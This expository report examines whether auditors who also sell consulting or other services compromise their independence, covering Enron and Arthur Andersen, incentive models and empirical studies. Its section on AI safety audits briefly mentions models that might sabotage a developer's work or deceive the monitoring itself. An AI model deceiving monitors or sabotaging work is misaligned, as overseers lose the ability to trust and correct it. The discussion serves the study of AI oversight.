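# Independence of third-party auditors that also sell other services to the audited firm

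## What auditor independence means and what other services are

A third-party auditor is an organisation outside a company that checks the company's claims, systems or conduct against a standard and reports the result. The most familiar kind checks company accounts, while others inspect factories, vehicles and, more recently, AI models. The people who rely on the report (investors, lenders, regulators, customers) usually cannot check the company themselves, so the report is useful to them only if the auditor would have reported a serious problem. Many auditors also sell other services to the companies they audit, such as tax advice, software or management consulting, which accounting researchers call non-audit services. Regulators and researchers have argued since the 1970s over whether selling these services makes the audit worse.

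### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits and kept large debts off its books. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts. For the year 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Many people concluded that the fees for other services had compromised Andersen's independence, and in July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts what other services auditors may sell to the listed companies they audit.

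The case does give grounds for suspicion, because Andersen knew at least part of what was wrong at Enron and stood to earn a very large sum from it when it decided what to do. Fox News (2015) described documents that House of Representatives investigators had obtained about a meeting at Andersen in February 2001. Those present discussed the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who was also earning money from one of the off-the-books partnerships. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client. In August Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, brought Andersen her own concerns about the partnerships.

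That still doesn't show that the consulting caused the failure. Enron's mix of fees was ordinary. *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors*, from Sustainability Reports, gives totals compiled by the Investor Responsibility Research Center (IRRC), which studied corporate governance for investors. In the fees disclosed for fiscal 2000, companies paid their auditors $5.7 billion, 72% of it for services other than the audit. The median company's share was 61%, and Enron's was 52%. In the same year, Marriott paid Andersen $31.33 million, 97% of it for other work, and Sprint paid Ernst & Young about $64 million for other work. Neither company collapsed as Enron did. Other services may still have raised the risk of a bad audit across all these companies, but a single collapse can't show whether they did.

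There are also rival explanations. An audit fee of $25 million a year would have been worth protecting even if Andersen had never sold Enron any consulting, and the $100 million estimate, as reported, did not separate audit fees from consulting fees. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), published by Accountancy Age, the firm blamed the collapse mainly on Enron's "poor and very risky business decisions" and said it had communicated fully with Enron's audit committee. Andersen had a strong incentive to say this while investigators were at work, though an honest audit does not rescue a bad business. Five months later the Congressional Research Service (2002), which briefs members of Congress, still listed the effect of the consulting on Andersen's independence as an open question.

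Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead cite Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This fits Andersen as a whole poorly, since Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of the roughly $9 billion the firm took in each year worldwide. The argument works better for the partners and the office that served Enron, because their standing depended on that one client.

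### Finding a problem and reporting it

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave researchers a way to say what exactly had failed in a case like this. She defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is good, which is reasonable but doesn't separate what an auditor knew from what it said. DeAngelo's version does, because a joint probability breaks into two factors:

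audit quality = (chance of finding a serious problem) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

In an example with invented numbers, 100 audited firms each have a serious problem. The auditor finds the problem in 80 of them and reports 90% of what it finds, so it reports 72 problems and audit quality is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Of the 28 failures, 20 are problems the auditor didn't find and 8 are problems it found but didn't report.

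Suppose the same auditor now also sells these firms consulting, and the consultants pick up information that helps the audit team find 90 problems instead of 80. Suppose also that the team has become reluctant to upset a good customer and reports only 80% of what it finds. Quality is 0.9 × 0.8, which is 0.72 again. Anyone who counted only the reports would conclude that the consulting had made no difference, but the auditor is now withholding 18 known problems instead of 8.

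The remedy depends on which factor has changed. Better tools and more staff help an auditor that misses problems, but do very little for one that finds them and stays silent. Judging by the February meeting, Andersen's trouble lay at least partly in how it handled what it knew. The two factors can also affect each other, since an auditor that would rather not know about a problem can look less hard for it.

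Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote DeAngelo's full wording, in which the probability is "market assessed", meaning the one outsiders would assign. Outsiders cannot observe the true probability, and their estimate may be too high or too low. Gwilliam, Teng and Marnet (2014), in *How does joint provision of audit and non-audit services affect audit quality*, a review of this literature, likewise note that nobody can observe audit quality directly, although people can often recognise a failure afterwards.

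### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor can likewise be independent in fact or in appearance. It is independent in fact if its interests do not bias its judgement, and in appearance if an informed outsider would believe that they do not. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that consulting may bring the auditor closer to the client's managers, and that independence then becomes more elusive, "if not in fact, then certainly in appearance" (quoted by Gwilliam and colleagues).

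Independence in appearance matters because a report that nobody believes is useless, even when it is honest. Rule-makers cannot inspect independence in fact, which is a state of mind (auditors themselves may not notice that they have shaded a judgement), so they regulate fees, shareholdings and job moves. Such rules will sometimes catch an honest auditor whose contracts look suspicious and miss a timid one whose contracts look clean. A survey showing that investors distrust auditors who also sell consulting is evidence about appearance. To learn about independence in fact, researchers have to look for problems that the auditors missed or kept quiet about.

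### Paying for the audit and buying something else

Nearly every auditor has a conflict of interest, even if it sells no other services, because the company it audits pays its fee. DeAngelo explained how this could matter in another 1981 paper, which Simunic and Stein summarise. Audits cost less to carry out after the first year because the auditor already knows the client. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below the cost of the first audit and expect to make the money back later. They lose those later earnings if the client leaves, so even a client that buys only audits has some power over its auditor. But an auditor also risks losing its other clients if they learn that it covered up for one of them. A large firm has more clients to lose, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent.

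Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning curve to exist. Andersen is also a difficult case for the argument, because it had about as much to lose as an audit firm can have, yet it collapsed in 2002.

This report is about what selling other services adds to this basic conflict. The two problems are worth separating because a remedy for one can leave the other in place. Brundage and colleagues discuss several ways to stop AI developers paying their own auditors: insurers could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could raise a levy. Any of these would weaken the link between the audit fee and the verdict. But an auditor that is paid by a regulator and also sells the developer a consulting project could still lose the developer as a customer over an unfavorable verdict.

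Auditors have long sold other services. Gwilliam and colleagues report that one forerunner of Ernst & Young earned more than 90% of its income from insolvency work in 1870, and that auditing did not bring in more than half until 1900. Auditing then dominated for much of the twentieth century before consulting overtook it. In the United States, the largest accounting firms earned 70% of their revenue from audits in 1977 and 30% in 2000, while the share from consulting and other management advice grew from 12% to half. In Britain, by the end of the 1990s, statutory audits made up only 30% of what accounting firms earned from their clients among the 350 largest listed companies. The other work included preparing tax returns, designing computer systems, valuing assets and recruiting senior managers.

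### Kinds of commercial tie

Selling advice is only one way for an auditor to do business with the company it audits. A commercial tie, meaning any business link besides the audit contract, can take at least five forms:

- The auditor sells the audited firm advice or other professional work. This was Andersen's position.
- The auditor sells or resells the product under audit. A consultancy may build projects for its own customers on an AI developer's model, as Accenture does with the models of Anthropic. The money comes from those customers, so a list of payments between auditor and developer could miss most of it.
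- The auditor supplies a component, for instance the cloud servers that a model runs on or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It then has to judge its own work as well as its customer's.
- The auditor buys from the audited firm. An evaluator whose staff use a developer's model every day may have a discount or early access to lose.
- The auditor, or someone on its team, holds shares in the audited firm, which a harsh report could make less valuable.

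One organisation can have several of these at once. Shareholding is a current problem in AI because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) own equity in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Some difficulties would remain, because an index fund may contain the company or one of its large shareholders, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares at short notice.

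Two other conflicts of interest often come up in the same discussions, but they don't arise from selling other services to the audited firm. A non-profit evaluator may depend on a donor who has invested in an AI company or has friends there, but the evaluator itself does no business with that company. Staff who move between auditors and developers may bring old loyalties or hope for a job offer. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between the two jobs, which would not address the conflict created by a consulting contract.

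### What an AI safety audit examines

An AI safety audit is a third-party check of an AI developer's models, safeguards or safety practices. Brundage and colleagues propose a demanding version, in which auditors would use extensive non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons), unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from how people use the system, such as emotional dependence on it.

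The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one model can mislead. For example, the flagship product may be well guarded while an internal version with wider permissions is not. The paper grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them.

| Assurance level | Length | What auditors can see | What could still escape them |
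|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; safety documents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
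| 4, very high | Continuous | The above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that no one has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, about $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two. In January 2026 they thought only the lowest level could be achieved immediately. They count among the first examples of that level a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. At these prices, the audit fee could easily be the smallest part of what a large consulting or cloud company earns from a developer.

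Financial auditors follow settled rules, and in the United States a public board inspects those that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues find no comparably detailed, generally accepted criteria for frontier AI, so an auditor inclined to be lenient can choose an easy test without having to suppress any findings. A developer can also change a model's safeguards within days of the auditor's visit, whereas financial accounts describe a year that is over.

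Financial auditors and AI evaluators also differ in how they get access. Listed companies must be audited, but the authors describe AI developers as taking part voluntarily, under confidential contracts whose terms the developers largely shape. An evaluator may therefore soften its findings to keep its access to the next model. This pressure applies even to a non-profit that takes no money from the developer.

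Developers also have much influence over what the public reads. An auditor may tell the developer about a problem without anyone telling the public, so DeAngelo's chance of reporting splits into the chance that the developer is told and the chance that the public is. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to let companies fix problems before publication. This is sensible, but a reader who finds no mention of a problem cannot tell whether the developer fixed it, the auditor missed it, or somebody left it out.

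## How income from other services can change what an auditor reports

An auditor that finds a serious problem can report it, or it can sign a lenient report that plays it down or omits it. The auditor may lose the client if it reports the problem, and may lose much more if it signs a lenient report and somebody later discovers what happened. Economists usually treat the choice as a comparison of these two expected losses. Income from other services matters because it increases the expected loss from reporting the problem.

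### When leniency pays

In the simplest version, a lenient report pays when

p × (a + c) × T > q × L

The left side is the profit the auditor puts at risk by reporting honestly, where p is the chance that an honest adverse report loses the client, a and c are the yearly profits from the audit and from other services, and T is the number of years of profit at stake. The right side is the expected cost of leniency, where q is the chance that the leniency is discovered and L is the auditor's resulting loss from damages, fines and lost clients.

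The table uses an invented example. The auditor has a 50% chance of losing the client if it issues an adverse report and a 5% chance of being discovered if it is lenient. The audit earns $2 million a year, and five years' profit is at stake.

| Situation | Profit at risk from honesty | Expected cost of leniency | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only, L = $200m | 0.5 × $2m × 5 = $5m | 0.05 × $200m = $10m | Honesty |
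| Other services add $8m a year | 0.5 × $10m × 5 = $25m | $10m | Leniency |
| The same, but L = $600m | $25m | 0.05 × $600m = $30m | Honesty |

If exposure would cost the auditor $200 million (L), leniency becomes more profitable than honesty once other services earn more than $2 million a year. To make honesty more profitable for the auditor earning $8 million from them, a regulator would have to raise L above $500 million or raise the chance of exposure from 5% to more than 12.5%.

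Only the sum of a and c matters here. A client that bought no consulting, but whose audit earned $10 million a year, would create the same temptation. So the inequality gives no reason to think consulting income is worse than audit income, unless it is larger or easier for the client to take away. Gwilliam and colleagues report a strong perception that auditors who lose the audit also lose the other work, though they say there is little direct evidence of this. They also report a conventional view that the other work is more profitable.

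In the formula, a and c are profits the auditor could not replace. If its consultants could start work for another customer next week, losing this client costs the auditor little, however large the fees. The chance of losing the client also depends on how hard auditors compete for each other's clients. Gwilliam and colleagues think that weak competition for existing clients helped British auditors stay independent for much of the twentieth century, since a client with few alternatives could not easily threaten to leave.

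### Cheap first audits and large audit firms

Even in a competitive market, an auditor can lose future profit if a client leaves. *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why in its argument about cheap first audits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's audit costs the auditor $3 million in the first year, while it learns the business, and $2 million in each of the next five. Competition forces the auditor to bid $2 million for the first year, a loss of $1 million. It then charges $2.2 million a year for five years, so it breaks even over the whole period (ignoring interest). But after the first year it has $1 million of profit still to come, and only if the client stays. The early loss doesn't bias its judgement, because no report will bring that money back, but the prospect of losing the later profit might.

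Auditors that expect to sell other services can charge even less for the first audit. Gwilliam and colleagues describe complaints in Britain and the United States that firms priced audits below cost to win consulting work, with examples of new auditors who undercut the old one and then sold the client far more in other services. They don't find the wider evidence for this compelling. Levitt, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman, complained in 1996 that the audit should not be "a loss-leader retained as a foot in the door". Where this happens, a is near zero or negative, and almost everything the auditor stands to lose is consulting.

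DeAngelo's case for large auditors rests on the other side of the inequality, which is what the auditor could lose. The future profits from its other clients act like a deposit that it risks losing if it covers up a problem. Simunic and Stein accept parts of this reasoning, but they find the link between the size of the deposit and the chance of discovering a problem very vague. An auditor with much to lose has a reason to report the problems it knows about, but a weaker reason to look for them.

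Consulting can increase both what an auditor gains from leniency and what it loses if exposed. Suppose an auditor has 100 other clients, each worth $10 million in audit profit over five years, and exposure would drive away a fifth of them. The loss is $200 million, the L in the table. If the auditor sells consulting to all of them at the same rate as to the first client, each is worth $50 million and losing a fifth of them costs $1 billion. The expected cost of leniency rises to $50 million, twice the $25 million at risk, so honesty is again the more profitable choice. On these assumptions, consulting is dangerous mainly when the auditor sells unusually much of it to one client rather than the same amount to all.

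Much depends on whether consulting customers leave after an audit scandal. A company that hired the firm to install software may not care that it was too lenient in auditing another company. If such customers stay, L remains near $200 million. Theory has not settled the matter. Bleibtreu and Stefani (2022) point out in *The interdependence between market structure and the quality of audited reports* that a 1988 model by Beck and colleagues gave conditions under which other services raise the auditor's stake in one client, but did not establish how that stake compares with the auditor's total income from all clients.

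A client's size alone can also make leniency riskier for the auditor, because a bigger client's collapse would attract more attention. This may be why *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how auditors treat their large clients, found that among companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger ones might not survive.

### Hoped-for sales and quiet punishment

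The fees that an auditor has already earned should not affect its report, since it keeps them either way. In Bleibtreu and Stefani's model, therefore, only expected future fees affect the auditor's decision. Nearly half of the $100 million a year that Andersen thought it might earn from Enron would have come from business it did not yet have.

An auditor that sells its client no other services may still have a lot to lose from an adverse report. Suppose the auditor in the first row of the table sells no consulting but thinks it has an even chance of winning work worth $8 million a year, and that an adverse report would harm this prospect as much as it would harm the audit. The prospect is worth $4 million a year on average, so the profit at risk is 0.5 × ($2m + $4m) × 5 = $15 million, and leniency is more profitable. A table of last year's fees would not show this conflict. Conversely, an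 auditor with a long consulting contract that the client cannot cancel has large recorded fees but little at risk.

Consulting is also easier to withdraw than the audit. If a company dismisses its auditor after an adverse report, investors will ask why. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if managers give the next software project to another firm. Gwilliam and colleagues note that in Britain shareholders appoint the auditor in law, if not always in practice, while a consultant works essentially at the managers' behest.

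The inequality uses a single p for losing the audit and losing the consulting, but the two probabilities can differ. If an adverse report carries a 10% chance of losing the audit and a 60% chance of losing the consulting, the profit at risk is (0.1 × $2m + 0.6 × $8m) × 5 = $25 million. This is the same as before, even though the client will very probably keep its auditor. Without the consulting, it would be $1 million. This is the best argument for treating consulting income as a separate problem, since it gives managers a way to punish an auditor they could not risk dismissing.

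Bleibtreu and Stefani take the extreme case, in which a client that receives an adverse opinion always stops buying other services and always keeps the auditor. (A replacement would charge more for the audit and bring the client no benefit.) They also assume that the penalties for approving false accounts exceed the profit from consulting, so their auditor never knowingly signs a false report. Consulting still does damage, because it makes the auditor less keen to look. A thorough audit pays only when

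chance that the accounts are false × (expected penalty − future consulting profit) > cost of a thorough audit

If the expected penalty is $100 million and a thorough audit costs an extra $5 million (invented figures), an auditor without consulting work will investigate thoroughly whenever it thinks the chance of false accounts is above 5%. With $50 million of future consulting profit at stake, that threshold rises to 10%. Managers who understand this can misreport more often. In DeAngelo's terms, consulting has lowered the chance that the auditor finds a problem, while the chance that it reports a problem it has found remains 100%.

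### Models in which a ban can backfire

Several formal models do not lead to the conclusion that regulators should forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, although the simple inequality seems to imply it. This is mostly because the models include responses to the ban, or to the temptation, that the inequality leaves out.

In Kornish and Levine's (2004) model, as Bleibtreu and Stefani summarise it, the auditor answers to both managers, who can buy other services from it, and shareholders, who want a truthful report. If the shareholders can make the audit fee depend on what the auditor reports, they can offset whatever the managers offer. Over several periods, they can get the same effect by making reappointment depend on the report. However, Chan and Liu, in *The Effects of Restricting Nonaudit Services on Audit Quality and Audit Value*, note that the American profession's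 ethics code forbids audit fees that depend on the findings, which rules out the first remedy. The second requires shareholders to control reappointment in practice, and managers often have a large say in it.

Chan and Liu themselves come closest to the inequality above. Their auditor may discover that a company is in worse shape than it claims. If the auditor hides this and the company happens to succeed anyway, the auditor sells it consulting. If the company fails, the auditor pays damages. It therefore hides the bad news when

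chance of success × consulting profit > chance of failure × damages

For a weak company with a 60% chance of surviving, the auditor stays silent if the consulting profit exceeds two-thirds of the damages. A sufficiently tight cap on other services removes this incentive, so the auditor reports everything it finds, but it also puts less effort into the audit. In this model, the auditor learns things from a thorough audit that make its later consulting more valuable (knowledge spillover), so a cap reduces the reward for thoroughness.

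How a cap affects audit quality depends on the damages the auditor faces. When damages are small, only a very tight cap produces honest reports, and the lost effort outweighs the gain in honesty. Suppose an auditor finds 80 of 100 problems and reports 80% of them. It reports 64 problems, more than a fully honest auditor that finds only 60. When damages are large, a loose cap is enough and quality improves. The loss of effort is a real objection to bans where auditors face little liability, but only for services that draw on what the audit team has learned, because a thorough audit doesn't help an auditor resell a standard product.

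Chan and Liu also describe a model without any such learning, in which an auditor that finds fraud can bargain with the managers for consulting work. The prospect of this work makes the auditor search harder for fraud. That helps investors only if the auditor reports some of the fraud it finds, instead of always staying silent in exchange for consulting work.

In other models, a ban does harm through the market. The mechanism in *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?* (Friedman and Mahieux, 2021) does not involve independence. The model, as described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Separating Auditing from Consulting*, has three client companies with high, medium and low risk, a good expensive auditor, a cheaper and worse one, and a firm that sells only consulting. When a regulator bans auditors from advising the companies they audit, each company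 has fewer consultants to choose from and consulting prices rise. The good auditor may then stop auditing the medium-risk company and sell it consulting instead, in which case that company moves to the worse auditor. The average quality of audits can fall even though the good auditor invests more in quality than before.

The model's result depends mostly on two assumptions, that companies that want more auditing also want more consulting, and that every company wants its auditor to find problems. The second assumption fits badly with the cases that worry regulators, in which managers would rather the auditor found nothing. The model still shows how a ban could have drawbacks even if all auditors were perfectly honest.

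Bleibtreu and Stefani find another drawback of banning lucrative services when their model lets auditors enter and leave the market. A ban makes auditors more diligent at first, because they no longer have consulting income to lose, but it also reduces their profits, and over time some close. Their clients must then hire auditors who know less about their kind of business, which makes misreporting easier and can outweigh the initial gain. This result depends on the assumption that competition has already driven auditors' profits to zero, so that any loss of income forces some of them out. The assumption is doubtful for the largest audit firms. According to UCLA Anderson Review, four firms audit about 98% of the companies in the main American and British share indexes. Those firms could probably absorb a fall in profit, though the damage would be severe if one of them did leave.

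### Partners' pay and unconscious bias

The analysis so far treats the auditor as a single decision-maker who weighs the firm's profits, but in practice a partner or a small team decides, and what is good for the firm may be bad for them. In the third row of the table, honesty is the better financial choice for the firm. Suppose that losing the client would cost the partner in charge $1 million in future pay, while exposure would cost that partner only $5 million, because colleagues share most of the firm's loss and the partner may have retired by then. With the same probabilities, the partner's expected cost is 0.5 × $1m = $500,000 for an honest report and 0.05 × $5m = $250,000 for a lenient one. The partner therefore has a financial reason to issue a lenient report even though an honest one would be better for the firm.

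Other pay arrangements reverse this. If all the partners share profits equally, the partner in charge loses very little when a client leaves, but may still lose their career if a cover-up is exposed. So the firm's total income from a client is a poor measure of the temptation to cover up problems unless we know who gets credit for the sales. *What's in a Name?* (2022) uses another formal model to compare audits in which the public learns the partner's name with audits in which it doesn't. Naming partners should make exposure more damaging to them, but it doesn't change their rewards for keeping the client.

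The inequality also assumes that the auditor knows it is being lenient. Much of an audit is judging estimates, such as how much of a disputed debt a customer will ever pay, and people who would lose from one answer can come to believe the other in good faith. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore are well known for applying this idea to auditors. Gwilliam and colleagues cite related work by Bazerman and others from 1997, along with testimony to the SEC in 2000 about "subtle but powerful psychological factors" that skew the judgement of people with a stake in the outcome. Consulting could add to the bias even if it brought in little money, because it puts the auditor's staff in regular contact with the managers, who often have a similar background and training, while the auditor never meets the shareholders.

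Bigger penalties work less well against this kind of leniency. Raising L to $600 million deters an auditor who weighs the risk of exposure, but an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are sound sees no such risk. Penalties might still help indirectly, for example by leading firms to have a partner with no stake in the client review difficult judgements.

The two explanations also predict different patterns. In the table's example, with L at $200 million, a calculating auditor ignores $1 million a year of consulting profit but gives in to the client at $3 million, whereas an unconsciously biased one might shade its judgement slightly at $1 million and a little more at $3 million. The two patterns would be hard to distinguish in data from many companies, because auditors have different thresholds and their sudden changes would average out to a gradual one.

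## What studies of company audits found about fees for other services

Theory doesn't settle whether fees for other services make audits worse, so researchers have studied company records. This research required companies to publish what they paid their auditors, which Australia made mandatory from 1971 and Britain from 1991. American companies began publishing these fees in February 2001. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022, only five of which appeared before 2000.

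In most of these studies, researchers record how much each of a few hundred or a few thousand companies paid its auditor for other services, then check whether the companies that paid more also show more signs of a poor audit. They adjust for other differences between the companies, such as size and debt.

### How researchers measure audit quality

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they use stand-ins. A very common one is based on accruals, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in. If a company delivers $10 million of goods in December and the customer pays in March, the sale counts towards this year's profit but next year's cash. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they depend on managers' estimates, and managers who want a higher profit can record sales too early or understate how many customers will default.

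Researchers therefore predict each company's accruals from what is typical in its industry. If the prediction is $4 million and the company reports $7 million, it has $3 million of unusual accruals, known in accounting research as "discretionary" or "abnormal" accruals. The researchers treat the $3 million as a sign that managers may have adjusted the profit and that the auditor let them.

Unusual accruals are a weak sign of a poor audit. The $3 million may come from a large genuine order, and even deliberate adjustments often stay within accounting rules, in which case the auditor had nothing to report. Accruals also reverse, so a new finance chief who writes off too much in one year automatically makes later profits look too high. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, said in 2011 that it had found "no direct statistical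 relationship" between the size of unusual accruals and the chance that its inspectors would find an audit failure. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, quote this as a reason to distrust measures taken from outside the audit.

The other common measures have different weaknesses.

| Measure | Why it may show a poor audit | What it misses |
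|---|---|---|
| Profits that just meet analysts' forecasts | Managers may have adjusted the figures to reach the target | The company may have traded well, or postponed real spending, which an auditor cannot prevent |
| Restated accounts | The company later had to correct accounts that the auditor had approved | Errors that nobody discovered |
| No going-concern warning | The auditor did not say that a struggling company might fail | Cases where silence was reasonable; anything that goes wrong at healthy companies |
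| Inspection findings | A reviewer found too little evidence in the auditor's files, or a breach of auditing standards | Wrong conclusions backed by good paperwork; problems the reviewer also overlooked |

Restatements are probably the best of the public measures. Quick and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which auditors and investors preferred them, and Rajgopal and colleagues reached the same view by comparing several measures with allegations of bad auditing. But restatements are rare, and the auditor is not always to blame. Bell and colleagues mention a sample of 492 restatements in which 185 companies faced litigation over the matter, and the auditor was a defendant in only 65 of those cases.

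Going-concern warnings come closest to a decision that the client would want to influence, because a warning can make it much harder for the company to borrow. Researchers can check whether the auditors of companies that went bankrupt had warned investors the year before. But auditors may also omit a warning because they fear it would cause the company to fail, which has nothing to do with consulting fees.

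### The dispute over unusual accruals

The central dispute began with the first American fee disclosures. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) reported that companies paying more for other services had larger unusual accruals and were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' forecasts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the sample was 3,074 non-financial companies that disclosed their fees between February and June 2001. More than 95% of them bought other services from their auditor, and the average company spent about half its auditor fees on them. The SEC had previously relied on data suggesting that just over a quarter of companies bought any.

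One study compared companies that missed the consensus forecast by a cent a share with companies that met it or beat it by a cent. Such small differences should be mostly luck, so a surplus of companies that just reached the forecast suggests that managers adjusted the figures. A representative company's chance of just reaching the forecast was 8% higher in the quarter of the sample with the largest share of fees for other services than in the quarter with the smallest. Even if this means eight percentage points, the larger possible reading, only about one more company in twelve would reach its forecast.

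In their third test, companies with high fees for other services were no more likely to report a small rise in profit over the previous year. Karen Nelson, a co-author, said that investors at the time cared mainly about forecasts, so managers had little reason to adjust profits to beat the previous year's. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to find once the result is known.

Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew re-examined the question in 2003 and, according to Quick and colleagues, also found larger unusual accruals at companies with high fees for other services, but only when they ignored whether the accruals raised or lowered profits. The relationship disappeared when they looked only at accruals that raised profits, which matters because an auditor that gives in to managers would usually be expected to let them overstate profits. They also found no relationship between the fees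 and meeting forecasts.

Managers sometimes want to understate profits too. They can take a large charge in a good year and reverse it in a bad one, which accountants call "cookie jar" accounting. Nelson counted this among the practices her study may have picked up. In 2011, Krishnan and colleagues found some support for this in American data, where other services were linked only to accruals that lowered profits. The direction test therefore weakens the original finding but does not refute it.

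Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, studied 1,871 clients of the five largest audit firms. They used a different measure of fees, dividing each client's fees by the auditor's total American revenue or by an estimate of the revenue of the office that did the audit. They found no significant relationship between these ratios and unusual accruals.

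Their measure fits DeAngelo's theory better, since an auditor's temptation depends on how much it would lose if the client left. The share of a client's fees that goes to other services can mislead. Suppose two companies each pay $1 million for other services, but the first pays $1 million for its audit and the second pays $500,000. Other services make up 50% of the first company's fees and 67% of the second's, but the second company may simply have bought a smaller audit. Frankel and colleagues also found that companies with higher audit fees showed fewer signs of adjusted profits, so some of the apparent harm from other services could come from less thorough audits.

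The results of later studies also depended on the measure used. Larcker and Richardson reported in 2004 that audits looked worse when they measured the share of fees going to other services, but better when they used other measures of the client's importance. In 2006, Dee and colleagues found evidence of harm using the share of fees, but not using other fee measures, such as total spending on other services. Because the apparent harm disappears or reverses under other reasonable measures, these results are poor grounds for confidence that selling other services harms audits or that it does not.

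### Warnings about companies in trouble

In 2002, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam examined financially distressed American companies and found no sign that auditors earning more from other services were less willing to issue going-concern warnings. This is better evidence about independence than an accruals study, because the researchers observed what the auditors reported.

Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of going-concern warnings. Ten found no relationship between the warnings and fees for other services, four found fewer warnings where those fees were higher, and five had results that varied by type of service, client or period. Studies of qualified opinions, in which the auditor formally objects to something in the accounts, are more evenly divided. Of 14 such studies, six found no relationship and six found fewer qualified opinions at companies that paid more for other services.

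Finding no relationship is less reassuring when the sample is small. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* (Read, 2015) found no significant relationship between fees for other services and auditors' warnings among 203 American companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. To take invented rates, if auditors had issued warnings for 60% of the companies that bought few other services and 50% of those that bought many, with half the companies in each group, ten more failures in every hundred would have come without warning. That would be a serious difference, but a standard statistical test on a sample of this size would miss it about seven times in ten.

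Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from other services issued fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients. Fewer warnings don't always mean worse audits. The auditors may have withheld warnings to please a good customer, or they may have known the client well enough to avoid needless ones. Researchers have to compare the warnings with what later happened to the companies to tell which explanation is right.

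Ferguson and colleagues' 2004 British study is harder to explain away because it found the same pattern on three different measures. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had larger unusual accruals, more restatements, and more public criticism or official investigation of their accounts.

### Sales that the auditor hopes to make

All the studies described so far use fees for the current year, although in theory an auditor should care about income it could still lose. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, therefore looked at what the client bought afterwards. They argued that contracts under negotiation during the audit threaten independence more than work already completed. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, audit partners were under pressure to sell more services to the companies they audited, and clients that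 bought little could offer the most growth. The researchers expected audit quality to suffer when such clients went on to buy more, and they found that higher future fees did go with lower audit quality.

Using future purchases also avoids a problem with studying current fees. If consulting helps the auditor find problems but makes it less willing to report them, the two effects can cancel out. The auditor can't have learned anything from work it hasn't done yet, so any connection between next year's sales and this year's audit is more likely to come from the incentive.

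Quick and colleagues found the link between future fees and poor audits when they looked at unusual accruals and at companies moving ordinary costs into "special items" to make their core profit look higher. They found no link with restatements or going-concern warnings, and none at all in the period after Sarbanes-Oxley. A company that is about to expand may also have unusual accruals this year and need more advice next year, without anyone having influenced the auditor. And if managers reward a lenient auditor with work it never expected, future fees would go with poor audits even though the hope of earning them had not affected the auditor's judgement.

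*Auditor independence, current and future NAS fees and audit quality*, by Castillo-Merino, García-Blandón and Martínez-Blasco, applies the same approach to Spanish listed companies and separates the kinds of work. According to Quick and colleagues, future sales of general consulting were associated with more restatements and more companies narrowly reaching profit targets, while tax and audit-related work showed no such pattern. General consulting was not related to qualified opinions. This provides some support from outside the United States, though again only on some measures.

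### One audit firm's reviews of its own work

Bell and colleagues obtained a large international audit firm's internal assessments of 265 American audits. The firm's reviewers had judged whether the evidence in each file supported the auditor's opinion and whether the work followed auditing standards. On average across the 265 audits, Bell and colleagues found no relationship between fees for other services and the reviewers' ratings.

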